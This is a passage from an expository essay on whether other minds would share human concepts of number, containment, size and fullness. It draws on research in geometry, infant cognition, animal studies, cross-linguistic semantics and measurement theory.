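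Núñez thinks that estimating quantities is a precondition for arithmetic rather than an early form of it, just as balance is a precondition for snowboarding. Snowboarders need a sense of balance, which evolved, but nobody would call balance "approximate snowboarding" or say that humans evolved to snowboard. They also need boards, warm clothes and lessons, which come from culture. Many societies never went from estimating to arithmetic. He cites a survey of 189 Australian Aboriginal languages, 139 of which had no number words beyond three or four.

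Núñez also distrusts the results from trained animals. One monkey task took more than four months and 20,000 trials to teach, and the animals then reached 75% accuracy at a ratio of 3:4. Wild monkeys receive no such training, and researchers rarely publish their failures. Núñez holds that an animal that grasped eight would distinguish it from seven every time, not just more often than chance.

The complaint about training hardly applies to experiments with newborns or chicks, which involve no such training. His requirement of a symbol also settles part of the question by definition, since no wild animal could meet it. The requirement of exactness is more serious, because exactness matters in practice to anyone who has to know whether a single sheep is missing.

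The philosophers Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck defend nearly the opposite view, that the number sense represents natural numbers such as 7 and rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers, such as 2/3), but not irrational numbers such as √2. In response, 62 researchers wrote 26 commentaries. One disputed point was whether the number sense represents numbers at all or only "numerosities".

An estimate can be imprecise and still be an estimate of number. Someone who guesses that a 320-metre hill is 300 metres high has misjudged its height, not accurately judged something vaguer. Similarly, a crow that pecks five times instead of four seems better described as getting the number wrong than as not responding to number at all, at least where experimenters have ruled out area and other clues.

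But representing a number roughly is different from having the concept of exact number that the shepherd needs. The approximate system has no equivalent of the successor rule. If a lamb joined a flock of 37, a crow might form the same estimate as before, while the shepherd would be one pebble short.

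## Containment: what "inside" means in geometry, infancy and language

The shepherd checks his flock with two containers, the fold and the bucket, both open at the top. A bird could fly out of the fold, and the pebbles fall out of the bucket if someone turns it over. Geometry defines "inside" exactly, but only for boundaries without gaps, so its definition excludes many things people ordinarily call containers.

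### Closed boundaries and open bowls

The basic result is the Jordan curve theorem, named after the French mathematician Camille Jordan. A loop on a flat surface that never crosses itself divides the surface into exactly two regions, a finite one inside and an infinite one outside, and every continuous path between them crosses the loop. This is true however crooked the loop is. If a fence winds like a maze and a sheep stands among its turns, a shepherd can find out whether the sheep is inside by walking in a straight line from it to open country and counting how many times he climbs the fence. If the number is odd, the sheep was inside, because each climb takes him from one region to the other.

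The theorem guarantees two sides, but we can tell which one is the outside only because it is infinite. On a globe, a fence along the equator has two equal sides, and nothing in the geometry makes either of them the inside. In three dimensions a loop doesn't separate anything, since a bird can fly over it. Enclosing the bird takes a closed surface, like an eggshell.

Everyday reasoning about space seldom involves exact shapes, and it is everywhere. Bennett and Cohn, in *Automated Commonsense Spatial Reasoning*, observe that most of the problems on one list of commonsense challenges for computers depend on it. In 1992 Cohn, with David Randell and Zhan Cui, had introduced a logic for such reasoning, the region connection calculus. It starts from a single undefined relation, "connected", which holds between two regions if they overlap or at least touch. One region is part of another if everything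 connected to the first is also connected to the second. Two regions overlap if they have a part in common, and they touch if they are connected without overlapping. The version known as RCC-8 uses these definitions to distinguish eight relations, and any two regions stand in exactly one of them:

| Relation of the first region to the second | Example |
|---|---|
| Disconnected | Japan and France |
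| Touching from outside | Spain and France |
| Partly overlapping | Turkey and Europe |
| Equal | Ceylon and Sri Lanka |
| A part that reaches the edge | Portugal and the Iberian Peninsula |
| A part that doesn't reach the edge | Kansas and the United States |
| A whole whose part reaches its edge | The Iberian Peninsula and Portugal |
| A whole whose part doesn't reach its edge | The United States and Kansas |

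Kansas is inside the United States because it is part of it. Lesotho is a separate country that South Africa surrounds completely, yet in RCC-8 the two countries have the same relation as Spain and France. To tell these cases apart, we have to add that South Africa cuts Lesotho off from the rest of the world's land. Similarly, an apple in a sealed box isn't part of the box, but it lies in a space that the cardboard separates from everywhere else.

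An apple can be lifted out of an open bowl through the top, so the bowl doesn't cut it off from its surroundings. In topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties unchanged by stretching and bending, a bowl is equivalent to a plate, because a potter can turn one into the other without tearing the clay. By this standard, the apple is outside the bowl and touching it.

We could try to recover the difference by taking shape into account. The convex hull of a bowl is the smallest region without dents that contains it, roughly what cling film would enclose if stretched across the rim. A small apple at the bottom of the bowl lies within the hull. But the hull of a cup also includes the gap in its handle, and a finger there isn't in the cup. If we turn a bowl over on top of an apple, the apple lies within the hull, but English speakers say it is under the bowl. And when someone heaps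 apples in a bowl, the top one is in the bowl even if it sits entirely above the rim, because the apples below hold it up and it will come along if someone carries the bowl. So the everyday meaning of "in" also involves solidity, weight and movement.

### How little we need to know about a box

Containment requires a little physics as well as geometry. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue (2017) wrote down part of what people know about containers in a logical language and used a theorem-proving program to check what follows from it. They discuss a story in which Wendy finds a beetle crawling on the inside of a cup, traps it with her hand, carries the cup outdoors and dumps the beetle on the lawn. Readers understand that the cup and the hand together made a closed container, and that Wendy took her hand away before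 the beetle fell out. They could follow the story without knowing the shape of the cup, and even if they thought a beetle was a small jellyfish.

Davis and colleagues identify four physical principles behind such inferences. Matter moves continuously, so the beetle can't vanish from the cup and reappear on the lawn. Contents can't pass through the material of the container. The container and its contents can change shape only within limits. And gravity keeps things from leaving an upright container through its open top.

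Davis and colleagues found that closed containers need no special law and no principle about gravity, because if things move continuously and can't overlap, whatever is in a rigid sealed box has to stay there. For open containers they had to add rules, such as the rule that an object in an upright container stays in it while someone carries the container upright.

Whatever is inside a rigid sealed box stays inside, regardless of what else is happening. If someone shakes a closed can half full of sand, a computer simulation has to start with the position of every grain and follow every collision to show that the sand stays in. The proof needs no facts about the grains. It also works in reverse, since anything outside the sealed box now can't have been inside it earlier. One fact about the boundary therefore replaces a huge number of facts about the contents, much as the angle of Wentworth's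 gear replaces facts about its atoms. This is a good reason to expect other minds to find the concept useful.

It is a weaker reason to expect other intelligences to have our version of containment. The whole theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and the program took 300 steps to prove that someone can put a small object into an open container with enough room and leave it there. Davis and colleagues don't suggest that people reason this way. They regard many of their choices as arbitrary and doubt that different minds all think about containers the same way.

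### What infants expect of containers

Infants handle cups and boxes long before they can talk about them, so researchers can use them to study containment without language. In *Infants' Knowledge About Occlusion and Containment Events* (2001), Hespos and Baillargeon measured looking times to find out whether impossible events surprised infants. An experimenter lowered a tall object either into a container or behind a screen until only the knob on its top was visible. This was possible when the container or screen was tall, but a short one couldn't have hidden so much of the object.

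Infants aged four and a half months noticed the problem with the screen. They looked at the impossible event for 34.2 seconds and the possible one for 26.7, according to study figures on a University of Western Ontario teaching page. They apparently saw nothing wrong with the container, since they looked at the impossible event for 30.1 seconds and the possible one for 31.7. Infants noticed that problem only at about seven and a half months, when they looked at the impossible event for 44.5 seconds and the possible one for 35.2.

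Hespos and Baillargeon conclude that infants sort events into categories, such as "behind" and "inside", and learn the rules for each category separately. An infant with one general principle about tall objects and short barriers would have applied it to both categories. So the younger infants probably treated going inside something as a distinct kind of event, but hadn't learned one of its most obvious consequences. By seven and a half months, an infant has seen many things go into cups, so the experiment can't show what a mind without that experience would expect.

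The distinction between "inside" and "behind" lasts into adulthood. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics* argues that containment attracts people's attention more than similar-looking cases where one object only hides another. It also reports that people pay more attention to an object's width than to its height when it goes into a container. This makes sense because an object that is too wide won't go in, while one that is too tall will just stick out. In the experiments in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, adults looked for a target picture in a rapid series. They were more likely to mistake another picture for the target if both showed the same relation, even though the objects were different.

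Researchers still disagree about what longer looking means. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reviews the main possibilities, which are that infants have expectations about objects, respond to some simpler feature of the display, or want to investigate what they have seen. A simple preference for short containers can't easily explain Hespos and Baillargeon's results, because the younger infants showed no sign of that preference.

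Other animals share at least some of the expectations that understanding containment relies on. In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, dogs looked longer, and their pupils widened more, when a ball disappeared behind a pole or failed to appear in the gap between two screens as it passed behind them. They also spent longer exploring after seeing an object disappear in real life. These experiments tested hiding rather than containment, but they suggest that dogs expect objects to move continuously, which is one of the two principles that explain why things stay in a sealed box. Hermit crabs deal with containment itself when they choose empty shells that fit their bodies, but they could do this without any general idea of one thing being inside another.

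### Tight fit in Korean and English

A book put into a box that exactly fits it is both inside the box and tightly fitted to it. As Choi and colleagues (1999) explain, English speakers would usually describe this with "in", which they could also use if the box were much too large. Korean speakers would probably use the verb *kkita*, which describes the tight fit. They also use *kkita* for putting a ring on a finger, where English speakers say "on", but they use a different verb, *nehta*, for putting an apple in a bowl. The Korean categories therefore cut across the English division between "in" and "on".

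Children learn their own language's spatial categories early. In *Early sensitivity to language-specific spatial categories in English and Korean*, Choi and colleagues showed pairs of scenes to children aged 18 to 23 months, 20 of them learning English and 10 learning Korean. The children's gaze when they heard "in" or *kkita* indicated that they already understood the word as adult speakers do. Results like these made it plausible that children learn the concept of containment or tight fit from the words.

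Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, tested five-month-olds from English-speaking homes, who were too young to have learned either set of words. Two experiments used cylinders of different widths, which fitted either tightly or loosely. In a third, tight cylinders moved with the object they were attached to, while loose ones moved independently. The infants, like Korean-speaking adults but unlike English-speaking adults, noticed the difference between tight and loose fit. In the Harvard Gazette (2004), Spelke rejected the idea that children have to learn such concepts along with their language. She thinks infants start with more distinctions than any one language uses, and that people pay less attention to the ones their language leaves out.

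Infants between 9 and 14 months also distinguish tight containment from loose, whether they hear English or Korean at home. English-speaking adults did not make the distinction spontaneously in the same kind of test, but they still understand it from everyday experience, such as pulling a tight cork from a bottle.

The Korean words are a poor match for what the infants noticed. In *Why loose rings can be tight*, Chang, Choi and Ko asked 32 Korean-speaking adults and 87 children aged three to six to describe videos in which familiar objects fitted tightly or loosely. The adults used tight-fit words only 17 percentage points more often for tight events than for loose ones, and 11 of them used these words more often for the loose events. They chose words largely according to the objects. Everyone described a ring as fitting tightly, even when it was visibly loose, because rings usually fit tightly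 on fingers. For flowers and books, people tended to use loose-fit words even when the fit was tight.

The particular object influenced word choice more in older speakers. Chang and colleagues found that the objects adults most often described with tight-fit words in videos of tight fits were largely the same ones they described that way in videos of loose fits. Three-year-olds showed no such correlation. If Korean words simply preserved an inborn concept, we would expect children to apply them to any tight fit from the start. The finding doesn't conflict with what Hespos and Spelke observed in infants, but it makes their account of how infants' distinctions become words less convincing.

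What children will notice is also hard to predict from vocabulary. In *Rethinking the Origins of Cross‐Language Effects*, English-speaking children watched someone put one thing into another in a particular way, and then chose objects for themselves. When the experimenter had called the action "putting in", they chose objects suited to that exact action 56% of the time. They did so 29 percentage points less often when the experimenter used a more specific phrase, such as "slide in". The children noticed more detail when they heard "putting in", even though it applies to far more actions.

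### Nine languages and 71 pictures

Levinson and Meira (2003), in *‘Natural Concepts’ in the Spatial Topological Domain*, tested whether languages in general, not just English and Korean, have a word for "in". They and their colleagues showed 71 line drawings to speakers of nine unrelated languages, including Basque, Dutch, Lao and Tiriyó, which about 2,000 people speak in Brazil and Surinam. Each drawing showed two objects, and the researchers asked where one of them was. They then compared the prepositions in the answers, or the equivalent words that follow the noun in some languages.

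If containment were a universal category, speakers of each language should have used a single word for at least the clearest examples. When Levinson and Meira compared four of the languages in detail, they found no two drawings from the "in" or "on" groups that all four treated alike. Only three "under" drawings passed this test. Some languages had categories that English lacks. Tiriyó has a word for being in water and another for hanging down on both sides of a support, as a rider's legs do. Some Tiriyó speakers used the water word for a goldfish in a bowl of water, while others used a word for being in a container.

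Levinson and Meira then looked for weaker patterns. They measured how differently each language treats two drawings with the formula

*D* = (*N* − *n*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of spatial words its speakers used for the whole set and *n* is the number that they used for both drawings. Tiriyó speakers used 16 words in all and described one pair of drawings with the same two, so *D* was 14/16, or about 0.88. A pair with no word in common scores 1. The researchers added up the scores for all nine languages, and used a computer program to place the drawings on a map, with the ones that languages tended to treat alike close together. If languages grouped the drawings arbitrarily, they would be scattered evenly across the map.

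Instead, the drawings formed clusters, one of which consisted mainly of small, movable objects wholly or mostly inside containers. Drawings of a house inside a fence and an apple inside a ring were far from this cluster. The fence around a house is the closest example in the set to Jordan's closed curve, so the clearest example of "inside" in geometry is not a typical one in these languages. This evidence suggests that a speaker of one of them might well use different words for a sheep in a fold and a pebble in a bucket.

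Levinson and Meira doubt that the clusters require inborn concepts. Nearly every society today has many kinds of containers, but Australian Aboriginal people traditionally made little use of them, apart from fairly flat trays. Across Australian languages, a single word tends to cover both "in" and "under". Levinson and Meira suggest that having containers makes it worthwhile to have separate words for the two. They also suggest that "under" is closer to universal because it depends on natural surroundings and gravity rather than on things people build.

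The study was small, with only one speaker for one of the languages. The researchers also left out verbs, which in some languages convey much of the information about position. A language without a preposition for "in" may therefore express containment in another way, and its speakers could still understand containers.

### Good divisions and best examples

The languages could differ this much without being arbitrary. Khetarpal, Majid and Regier (2009), in *Spatial terms reflect near-optimal spatial categories*, argued that each of nine languages divides up the drawings about as well as possible. A good division puts similar scenes under the same word and dissimilar scenes under different ones, so that a listener can form a fairly accurate idea of the scene from the word. Many divisions can be almost equally good, just as we can divide a range of colours in different places without putting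 yellow and purple together.

The researchers measured similarity without relying on words by asking English and Dutch speakers to sort the drawings into piles. English and Dutch are closely related, so Carstensen (2011) repeated the test with speakers of Chichewa, a Bantu language of East Africa, and got the same result. *Spatial terms across languages support near-optimal communication* then added English and Maijɨki, a language of Peruvian Amazonia, to the nine languages being tested, and both also fitted the pattern.

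This explains how people who see the same similarities could end up with different words for them, but not whether a non-human mind would see those similarities. A creature that had never carried anything might group an apple in a bowl with an apple on a plate, because both apples touch china and neither is enclosed.

People agree about typical cases. In *"Natural concepts" revisited in the spatial-topological domain*, speakers of Dutch, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Spanish largely chose the same drawings as the best examples of spatial relations. This fits Wentworth's claim that minds settle on a few separate concepts rather than on points along a range, provided the claim is about the centres of categories and not their edges. But speakers of all seven languages live among cups, bags and boxes, so the Australian languages would be a harder test.

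Names for containers show a similar pattern. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin to name 60 ordinary containers, such as jars and bottles, and to sort them by similarity. The three groups gave similar judgments of which containers were alike, but divided them differently by name. So the differences in naming are weak evidence that the speakers think about containers differently.

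### Without gravity or hands

Enclosure looks like the hardest part of "inside" to avoid. Any creature that moves along continuous paths in a world with barriers has reason to distinguish the places it can reach from those it can't, and to do the same for its food and its enemies. Enclosure also occurs at very different sizes. A cell's membrane encloses its contents, as Davis and colleagues point out, and much of the life of a cell consists of moving material in and out. A bacterium has no concept of its inside, but a capable mind of almost any size would have enclosures to think about. Even Atiyah's jellyfish, which has nothing solid around it, encloses the food it has swallowed.

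Different minds need not agree about which things enclose others, because that depends on the contents and on how long they have to stay inside. A paper bag won't hold water for long, and a cardboard box won't hold light. A balloon holds helium for an afternoon but not for a month, so a creature that lived for centuries might regard it as an open container. That creature could still share our concept of containment, just as two shepherds can agree about counting while one counts sheep and the other counts families.

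Open containers depend on much more, including gravity and size. In an orbiting spacecraft, the slightest push can send an apple drifting out of a bowl, so a bowl is little use for storing apples. At the scale of an ant, surface tension affects water more than weight does, and water may cling inside a tiny cup that is upside down. At our size, an open cup is more convenient than a sealed one because gravity holds the contents in place and we can still reach them.

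People mostly handle such containers by reaching and carrying, and there is evidence that reach affects spatial language more generally. *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints* reports that 874 speakers of 29 languages chose between words like "this" and "that" depending on whether they could reach the object. But having hands isn't enough to make "in" a separate category, since Aboriginal Australian languages tend to use one word for "in" and "under".

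*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* puts containers in general under claim (d), that only minds of similar scale and circumstances would discover them. That seems right for bowls and buckets, but there is a good case for putting enclosure under claim (c), that every sufficiently capable mind would acquire it. A mind that had spent its whole life in orbit would probably understand why pebbles stay in a sealed tin, but it might wonder why the shepherd expects them to stay in an open bucket.

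## Relative size and fullness

A shepherd who looks into a bucket can see whether it holds any pebbles and how full it is. If he tips the pebbles into a smaller bucket, he has the same amount of stone, but the new bucket is fuller than the old one was. People use "bigger" to compare two things, "big" to compare a thing with others of its kind, and "full" to compare what a container holds with what it could hold. These ideas depend on different facts, so another mind might have one of them without the others.

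### Ordering and joining rods

Whether anyone can measure size with numbers depends on how things behave. If we have straight, rigid rods, we can lay two side by side, with one end of each level, and see which extends further. We can also join two by laying them end to end. The *Introduction* to *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce and colleagues, 1971) explains how these two operations are enough to assign numbers to lengths. We make many copies of a short rod, lay them end to end beside the rod we want to measure, and count them. If that rod is longer than 480 copies of a one-millimetre rod but shorter than 481, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres. We can narrow the range as far as we like by using copies of a shorter rod.

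In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder worked out what has to be true of the rods for this method to succeed. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give conditions that amount to the following:

- We can compare any two rods, and if *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*.
- Joining longer rods gives a longer result than joining shorter ones.
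- When we join three rods, it makes no difference which two we join first.
- Two joined rods are longer than either rod alone.
- If *a* is longer than *b*, some third rod is so short that *b* is still shorter than *a* after we join it on.
- Enough copies of any rod, however short, will exceed any other rod.

If all six conditions hold, there is a scale φ that gives longer rods larger numbers and satisfies

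φ(*a* joined to *b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*b*)

The only choice left is the unit. One person may record a rod's length as 0.48 metres and another as 48 centimetres, but both will find it twice as long as a 24-centimetre rod. Quantities that add up in this way are called extensive. Mass is also extensive, since we can order objects with a pair of scales and join them by putting them in the same pan.

The conditions concern the rods, not the person measuring them, and some quantities don't meet them. When we mix a hot gas with a cold one, the temperature of the mixture lies between the two rather than exceeding both. Volume meets the conditions only in some cases. Two jugs standing side by side hold the sum of their contents, but 50 ml of pure alcohol stirred into 50 ml of water makes only about 96 ml.

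Rods don't meet the conditions perfectly either, because the fifth requires rods as short as we like, which is impossible if rods consist of atoms. Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* describes a version that avoids this problem by starting with a finite set of objects, any two of which balance each other. Two groups of these objects balance exactly when they contain the same number. A shepherd with identical pebbles could therefore compare two bucketfuls on a pair of scales, without counting or pairing the pebbles.

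Relying on sight causes a further difficulty. Krantz and colleagues note that rod *b* may look as long as *c*, and *c* as long as *d*, while *b* is visibly longer than *d*. This will happen to any creature that judges length by eye, because it cannot see small differences. Its judgments of "the same length" will contradict one another, though it may still be consistent about which of two clearly different rods is longer. To measure accurately, it would need a more sensitive method than sight for preparing its copies.

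Using addition to represent joining lengths is partly a convention. Krantz and colleagues point out that we could use a scale on which joining corresponds to multiplication. Suppose we assign the number 2ⁿ to a rod that is *n* units long. A rod of two units gets 4, a rod of three units gets 8, and the two joined together get 32, which is 4 × 8. Longer rods still get larger numbers, and the scale preserves all the facts about the rods. Krantz and colleagues say that people choose between such scales by convention and strongly prefer whatever makes calculation easy. The choice doesn't affect which rod is longer, or which rods match when joined. An alien's table of lengths might therefore look nothing like ours and still record the same facts.

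Philosophers disagree about whether end-to-end joining is also optional. Brian Ellis suggested laying two rods at a right angle and treating the distance between their free ends as their combined length. Rods of 3 and 4 units would then make 5, so the numbers that add would be the squares of the lengths (9 + 16 = 25). Krantz and colleagues accepted this as an alternative way of measuring length. Bozin disagrees in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement*, arguing that replacing one way of joining with another changes more than the numbers. Even if Ellis was right, a mind that joined rods at right angles would agree with us about which of two rods is longer, and we could convert its numbers into ours by taking square roots.

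Comparing things is much simpler than measuring them. To measure a rod, we have to make copies of a unit, join them end to end and count how many match the rod's length. A creature that had never counted anything could still find out which of two rods is longer by putting them side by side.

### Big for a mouse

A big mouse is a small animal, so to call something "big" we need a comparison class, which is the set of things we compare it with. If Goldie is a black fish and a pet, then she is a black pet. But if she is a big fish and a pet, she isn't necessarily a big pet, because some pets, such as horses, are much bigger than most fish.

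Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2009), in *Meaning and Context in Children’s Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, set out a common way of expressing this. A thing *x* is big in a context *c* if

size(*x*) > *s*(*c*)

where *s*(*c*) is a standard that depends on the context. If we are talking about gymnasts, the standard for "tall" is lower than if we are talking about women in general, so the same woman can be tall in one conversation and not in the other. Her height doesn't change, and neither does the meaning of the word.

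A child might manage without such a rule by memorising which mittens people call big and which trees people call tall. To rule this out, Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, invented "pimwits", pink cylinders with faces and flat hair. They showed four-year-olds nine pimwits, between one and nine inches tall, and asked them to put the tall ones in a red circle, then did the same for the short ones. Other children saw the same nine with four extra objects mixed in. Sixteen children took part in each version. The table gives the average cut-offs among the original nine, in inches.

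| What the children saw | Shortest pimwit called "tall" | Tallest pimwit called "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pimwits | 7.19 | 3.19 |
| Nine pimwits and four short ones | 5.44 | 2.19 |
| Nine pimwits and four tall ones | 8.44 | 3.69 |
| Nine pimwits and four short silver "tulvers" | 6.89 | 2.94 |
| The same objects, with the silver ones also called "pimwits" | 5.69 | 3.69 |

The children had never heard of pimwits, so they must have worked out the standard from the objects in front of them. Adding short pimwits lowered the standard for "tall" by almost two inches, but adding short silver objects that looked different and had another name hardly affected it. When the experimenters called the silver objects pimwits too, the standard dropped again, so a shared name was enough to put two very different-looking things in one comparison class.

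Barner and Snedeker leave open how children calculate the standard. One proposal is that "tall" means taller than average. The original pimwits had an average height of five inches, so in that case children should have accepted everything from six inches up. Their cut-off was more than an inch higher, and the same was true after the researchers added short or tall pimwits. The children's choices are closer to another proposal, that "tall" applies to roughly the tallest third.

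The results for "short" are less clear. Of the 80 children, 21 didn't call the shortest pimwit short, and some insisted that it was "small" or "little" instead. But every child whose answers the researchers recorded could say which of two pimwits was taller and which was shorter, including those who had trouble with "short".

Two minds could therefore agree about every comparison of size and still disagree about what is big, because they sort things into different kinds. But some boundaries may be less arbitrary. *Towards a Theory of Quantity* (Paritosh, 2002) proposes that people naturally divide a range of sizes at the points where other properties change. For example, an animal's surface area limits how fast it can lose heat and exchange gases. An animal ten times as long but the same shape would have a hundred times the surface and a thousand times the volume, so it couldn't live in the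 same way. A biologist from another planet might draw a line between small and large animals for this reason, without asking what humans call big. Paritosh offered this as a hypothesis to test, and it can't account for pimwits, which differed only in height.

### Choosing the larger one

Animals can respond to relative size even though they have no nouns to specify what to compare. Suppose a researcher rewards a pigeon for choosing the larger of two cards, then offers it that card and an even larger one. The pigeon should switch to the new card if it has learned to choose the larger one, but stay with the old card if it has learned to choose that particular card. Animals often switch, which psychologists call transposition. In 1918, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that hens trained with shades of grey mostly preferred a new shade to the one that had earned them food, and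 he concluded that they had learned a relation between shades.

In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could switch from the rewarded card to a larger one without any idea of "larger". He assumed that reward makes an animal inclined to approach the rewarded card and, to a lesser degree, cards of similar size, while lack of reward makes it inclined to avoid the other card and cards like it. In his account, the two tendencies combine to determine which card the animal chooses.

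| Card | Approach | Avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller training card, never rewarded | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Larger training card, rewarded | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| New card, one step larger | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| New card, two steps larger | 4 | 0 | 4 |

This animal prefers the first new card to the rewarded card only because the new card is less like the unrewarded one. But if we offer it both new cards, it will choose the smaller. Spence's theory therefore predicts that transposition will break down when the new cards differ greatly in size from the old ones, and in many experiments it does become less reliable.

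His theory doesn't explain everything. In 2005 Lazareva, Wasserman and Young found that pigeons chose by relative size more consistently when trained on several pairs of circles of different sizes instead of just one pair. An animal trained on one pair has little reason to ignore the actual sizes, but one trained on many pairs can get more rewards by learning the relation. So pigeons may be able to grasp the idea of "larger", even if they don't always use it.

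### The same water in a taller glass

Measuring an amount is useful only if the amount stays the same when we move it or change its shape. Adults take this for granted, but the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children often don't. After a child agreed that two identical glasses held equal amounts of water, he poured the water from one into a taller, narrower glass. Children under about seven usually said that the taller glass now had more. When he spread out one of two equal rows of counters, they made a similar mistake and said that the longer row had more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand conservation, the principle that rearranging something doesn't change how much of it there is.

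Later researchers suspected that the children were misreading the experimenter. An experimenter who asks a question, deliberately moves the counters and then asks it again seems to expect a different answer. In 1974 Rose and Blank asked the question only once, after the change, and children made fewer mistakes. That year McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" disturb the counters as if by accident, and many more children between four and six said the rows were still equal.

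The teddy may have made the task too easy, because children could have been watching him and not the counters. Moore and Frye (1986) tested this by having the teddy add or remove a counter. Children then did worse than when an adult made the change, often failing to notice that the number had changed. So some of the correct answers in the earlier experiment probably came from children who had paid no attention to the rows.

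Jerome Bruner varied the water task by hiding the glasses behind a screen, so that only their tops showed. More children said that the amount would stay the same when they couldn't see the level. After he removed the screen, the four-year-olds went back to saying that the taller glass had more, while most of the older children kept to their answer. The younger ones evidently had some idea that pouring doesn't add water, but they relied more on the high water level when they could see it.

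Piaget probably underestimated young children, but their mistakes are informative. Height is usually a good guide to amount, and it fails only when the width changes too. A mind that had only seen water in identical glasses could judge the amount by height and never be wrong. To stop relying on height, a creature has to move things between containers or see others do it.

### Three-quarters full

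Fullness is the contents of a container divided by its capacity. A 200 ml glass holding 150 ml of water is 150/200 = 0.75 full. A 600 ml jug holding 300 ml is 300/600 = 0.5 full. The jug holds twice as much water as the glass but is less full.

The unit makes no difference to fullness. If someone measures in fluid ounces, every volume is multiplied by the same number *k*, and

*kV* / *kC* = *V* / *C*

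where *V* is the volume of the contents and *C* is the capacity. The ends of the scale are fixed as well, since an empty glass is at 0 and a glass filled to the brim is at 1, whatever its size. Length has no such upper limit, because we can always join on another rod. Luce and Suppes call a count an absolute scale, since there is no unit to choose, and fullness is absolute in the same sense.

Fullness stays the same even on a multiplicative scale. Someone who used powers of two would record the glass's capacity as 2²⁰⁰ and its contents as 2¹⁵⁰. Dividing one by the other would not measure fullness, but 2¹⁵⁰ is 2²⁰⁰ raised to the power of 0.75, so the same three-quarters appears as an exponent. Two minds with very different arithmetic could therefore agree exactly on how full the glass is, provided they agreed on where its brim was.

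But fullness doesn't add up the way volume does. The glass and the jug together can hold 800 ml and contain 450 ml, so the pair is 0.5625 full, which is between their individual levels of 0.75 and 0.5. Within a single container, we can add a quarter to a half and get three-quarters, but if we add three-quarters to a half, the water overflows. Probability has a similar limit, since no event can have a probability above 1.

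Infants can respond to a ratio without the arithmetic needed to calculate one. In 2005 Duffy, Huttenlocher and colleagues showed infants of six and a half months a rod standing in a clear container until the infants lost interest. The infants then looked longer when the container changed size and the rod did not, so that the rod took up a different share of it. They did not look longer when both changed size in proportion, even though the rod's length had changed. Infants of this age seem to have trouble remembering a rod's length without something to compare it with.

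They can also notice the proportions of a mixture. McCrink and Wynn (2007) found that six-month-olds who had seen many pictures with two kinds of item in a ratio of 2:1 noticed a change to 4:1, but infants didn't distinguish 2:1 from 3:1. Rakoczy and colleagues (2014) let great apes choose between treats drawn unseen from two buckets of mixed food. The apes favoured the bucket with the higher proportion of the food they liked, rather than simply the one that contained more of it. All these animals are close relatives of ours, so the results are weak evidence of convergence, but they do show that a sense of proportion doesn't depend on language or schooling.

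Counting can interfere with judging proportions. Boyer, Levine and Huttenlocher (2008) asked schoolchildren to match mixtures of juice and water. The children did well when each mixture appeared as a continuous column, but worse when lines divided the columns into equal units, because they tended to match the number of units instead of the proportion. A mind like that of Atiyah's jellyfish, which knew only continuous quantities, would avoid this mistake.

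### "The big one" and "the full one"

Because the scale of fullness has a top, the word "full" doesn't need a comparison class. A jar is full if it can't hold any more, regardless of how full other jars are or whether there are any. English speakers say "completely full" but not "completely big", since size has no maximum. Syrett and Lidz (2010), in *30-Month-Olds Use the Distribution and Meaning of Adverbs to Interpret Novel Adjectives*, found that adverbs reflect this kind of difference and that children use them to work out what a new adjective means.

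Syrett and colleagues tested whether children treat the two words differently. A puppet asked 30 children aged three to five for one of two objects, and the children could refuse if the request made no sense. When the puppet asked for "the big one", nearly all of them handed over the larger block. They did so even when both blocks were small, which means they had lowered the standard for "big" to fit the pair. The 24 adults tested did the same.

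When asked for the full one of two partly filled jars, most of the adults refused and only 12% handed over the fuller jar, but 20 of the 30 children did. When the puppet asked for "the spotted one" and both discs had spots, 24 of the 30 children refused to choose, so they weren't hearing every adjective as a comparison. Many of them also knew that the fuller jar wasn't full. In an earlier experiment, 18 of these children had sorted a row of jars into full and not full. None of the 18 had called that jar full, but 11 of them now gave it to the puppet.

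The order of the questions had a large effect. All 15 children who saw the two partly filled jars before a full one handed over the fuller jar, but only 5 of the 15 who had already seen a full jar did so. In this and a follow-up experiment, children also hesitated over the partly filled jar, taking about 1.2 seconds from looking at it to touching it, compared with 0.8 seconds for a full jar and about 0.7 for the larger block.

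Syrett and colleagues conclude that the children knew what "full" means but were willing to let the puppet use the word loosely. The children chose the big one automatically but needed an extra moment of thought to choose a jar that was only close to full. The order effect could also mean that some children were unsure of the word until they saw a full jar, but that would not easily explain the 11 children who had earlier said that the jar wasn't full.

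Adults also use "full" loosely. A full glass of wine usually has a good deal of room at the top. The brim sets the limit, but people decide how close to it is close enough, and they decide differently for wine and petrol. So "full" has a firmer basis than "big" once two minds agree on the container, but it depends on their having containers.

### Words for size in every language

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have proposed a list of meanings, called semantic primes, that every language can express and that nobody can define in simpler terms. The list is part of their theory, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), and includes BIG, SMALL, ONE, TWO and INSIDE. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* gives sample phrases such as "something big, something small", and an earlier Griffith chart (2011) has "inside this something".

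Wierzbicka recalls in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* that the list grew for about three decades as specialists tested it on more languages. It had 61 entries in a 2006 book and stopped growing at 65 in 2014. The theory's website, NSM Approach, has tables of equivalents in languages as different as Arabic, Cantonese, Finnish and Ewe, a West African language.

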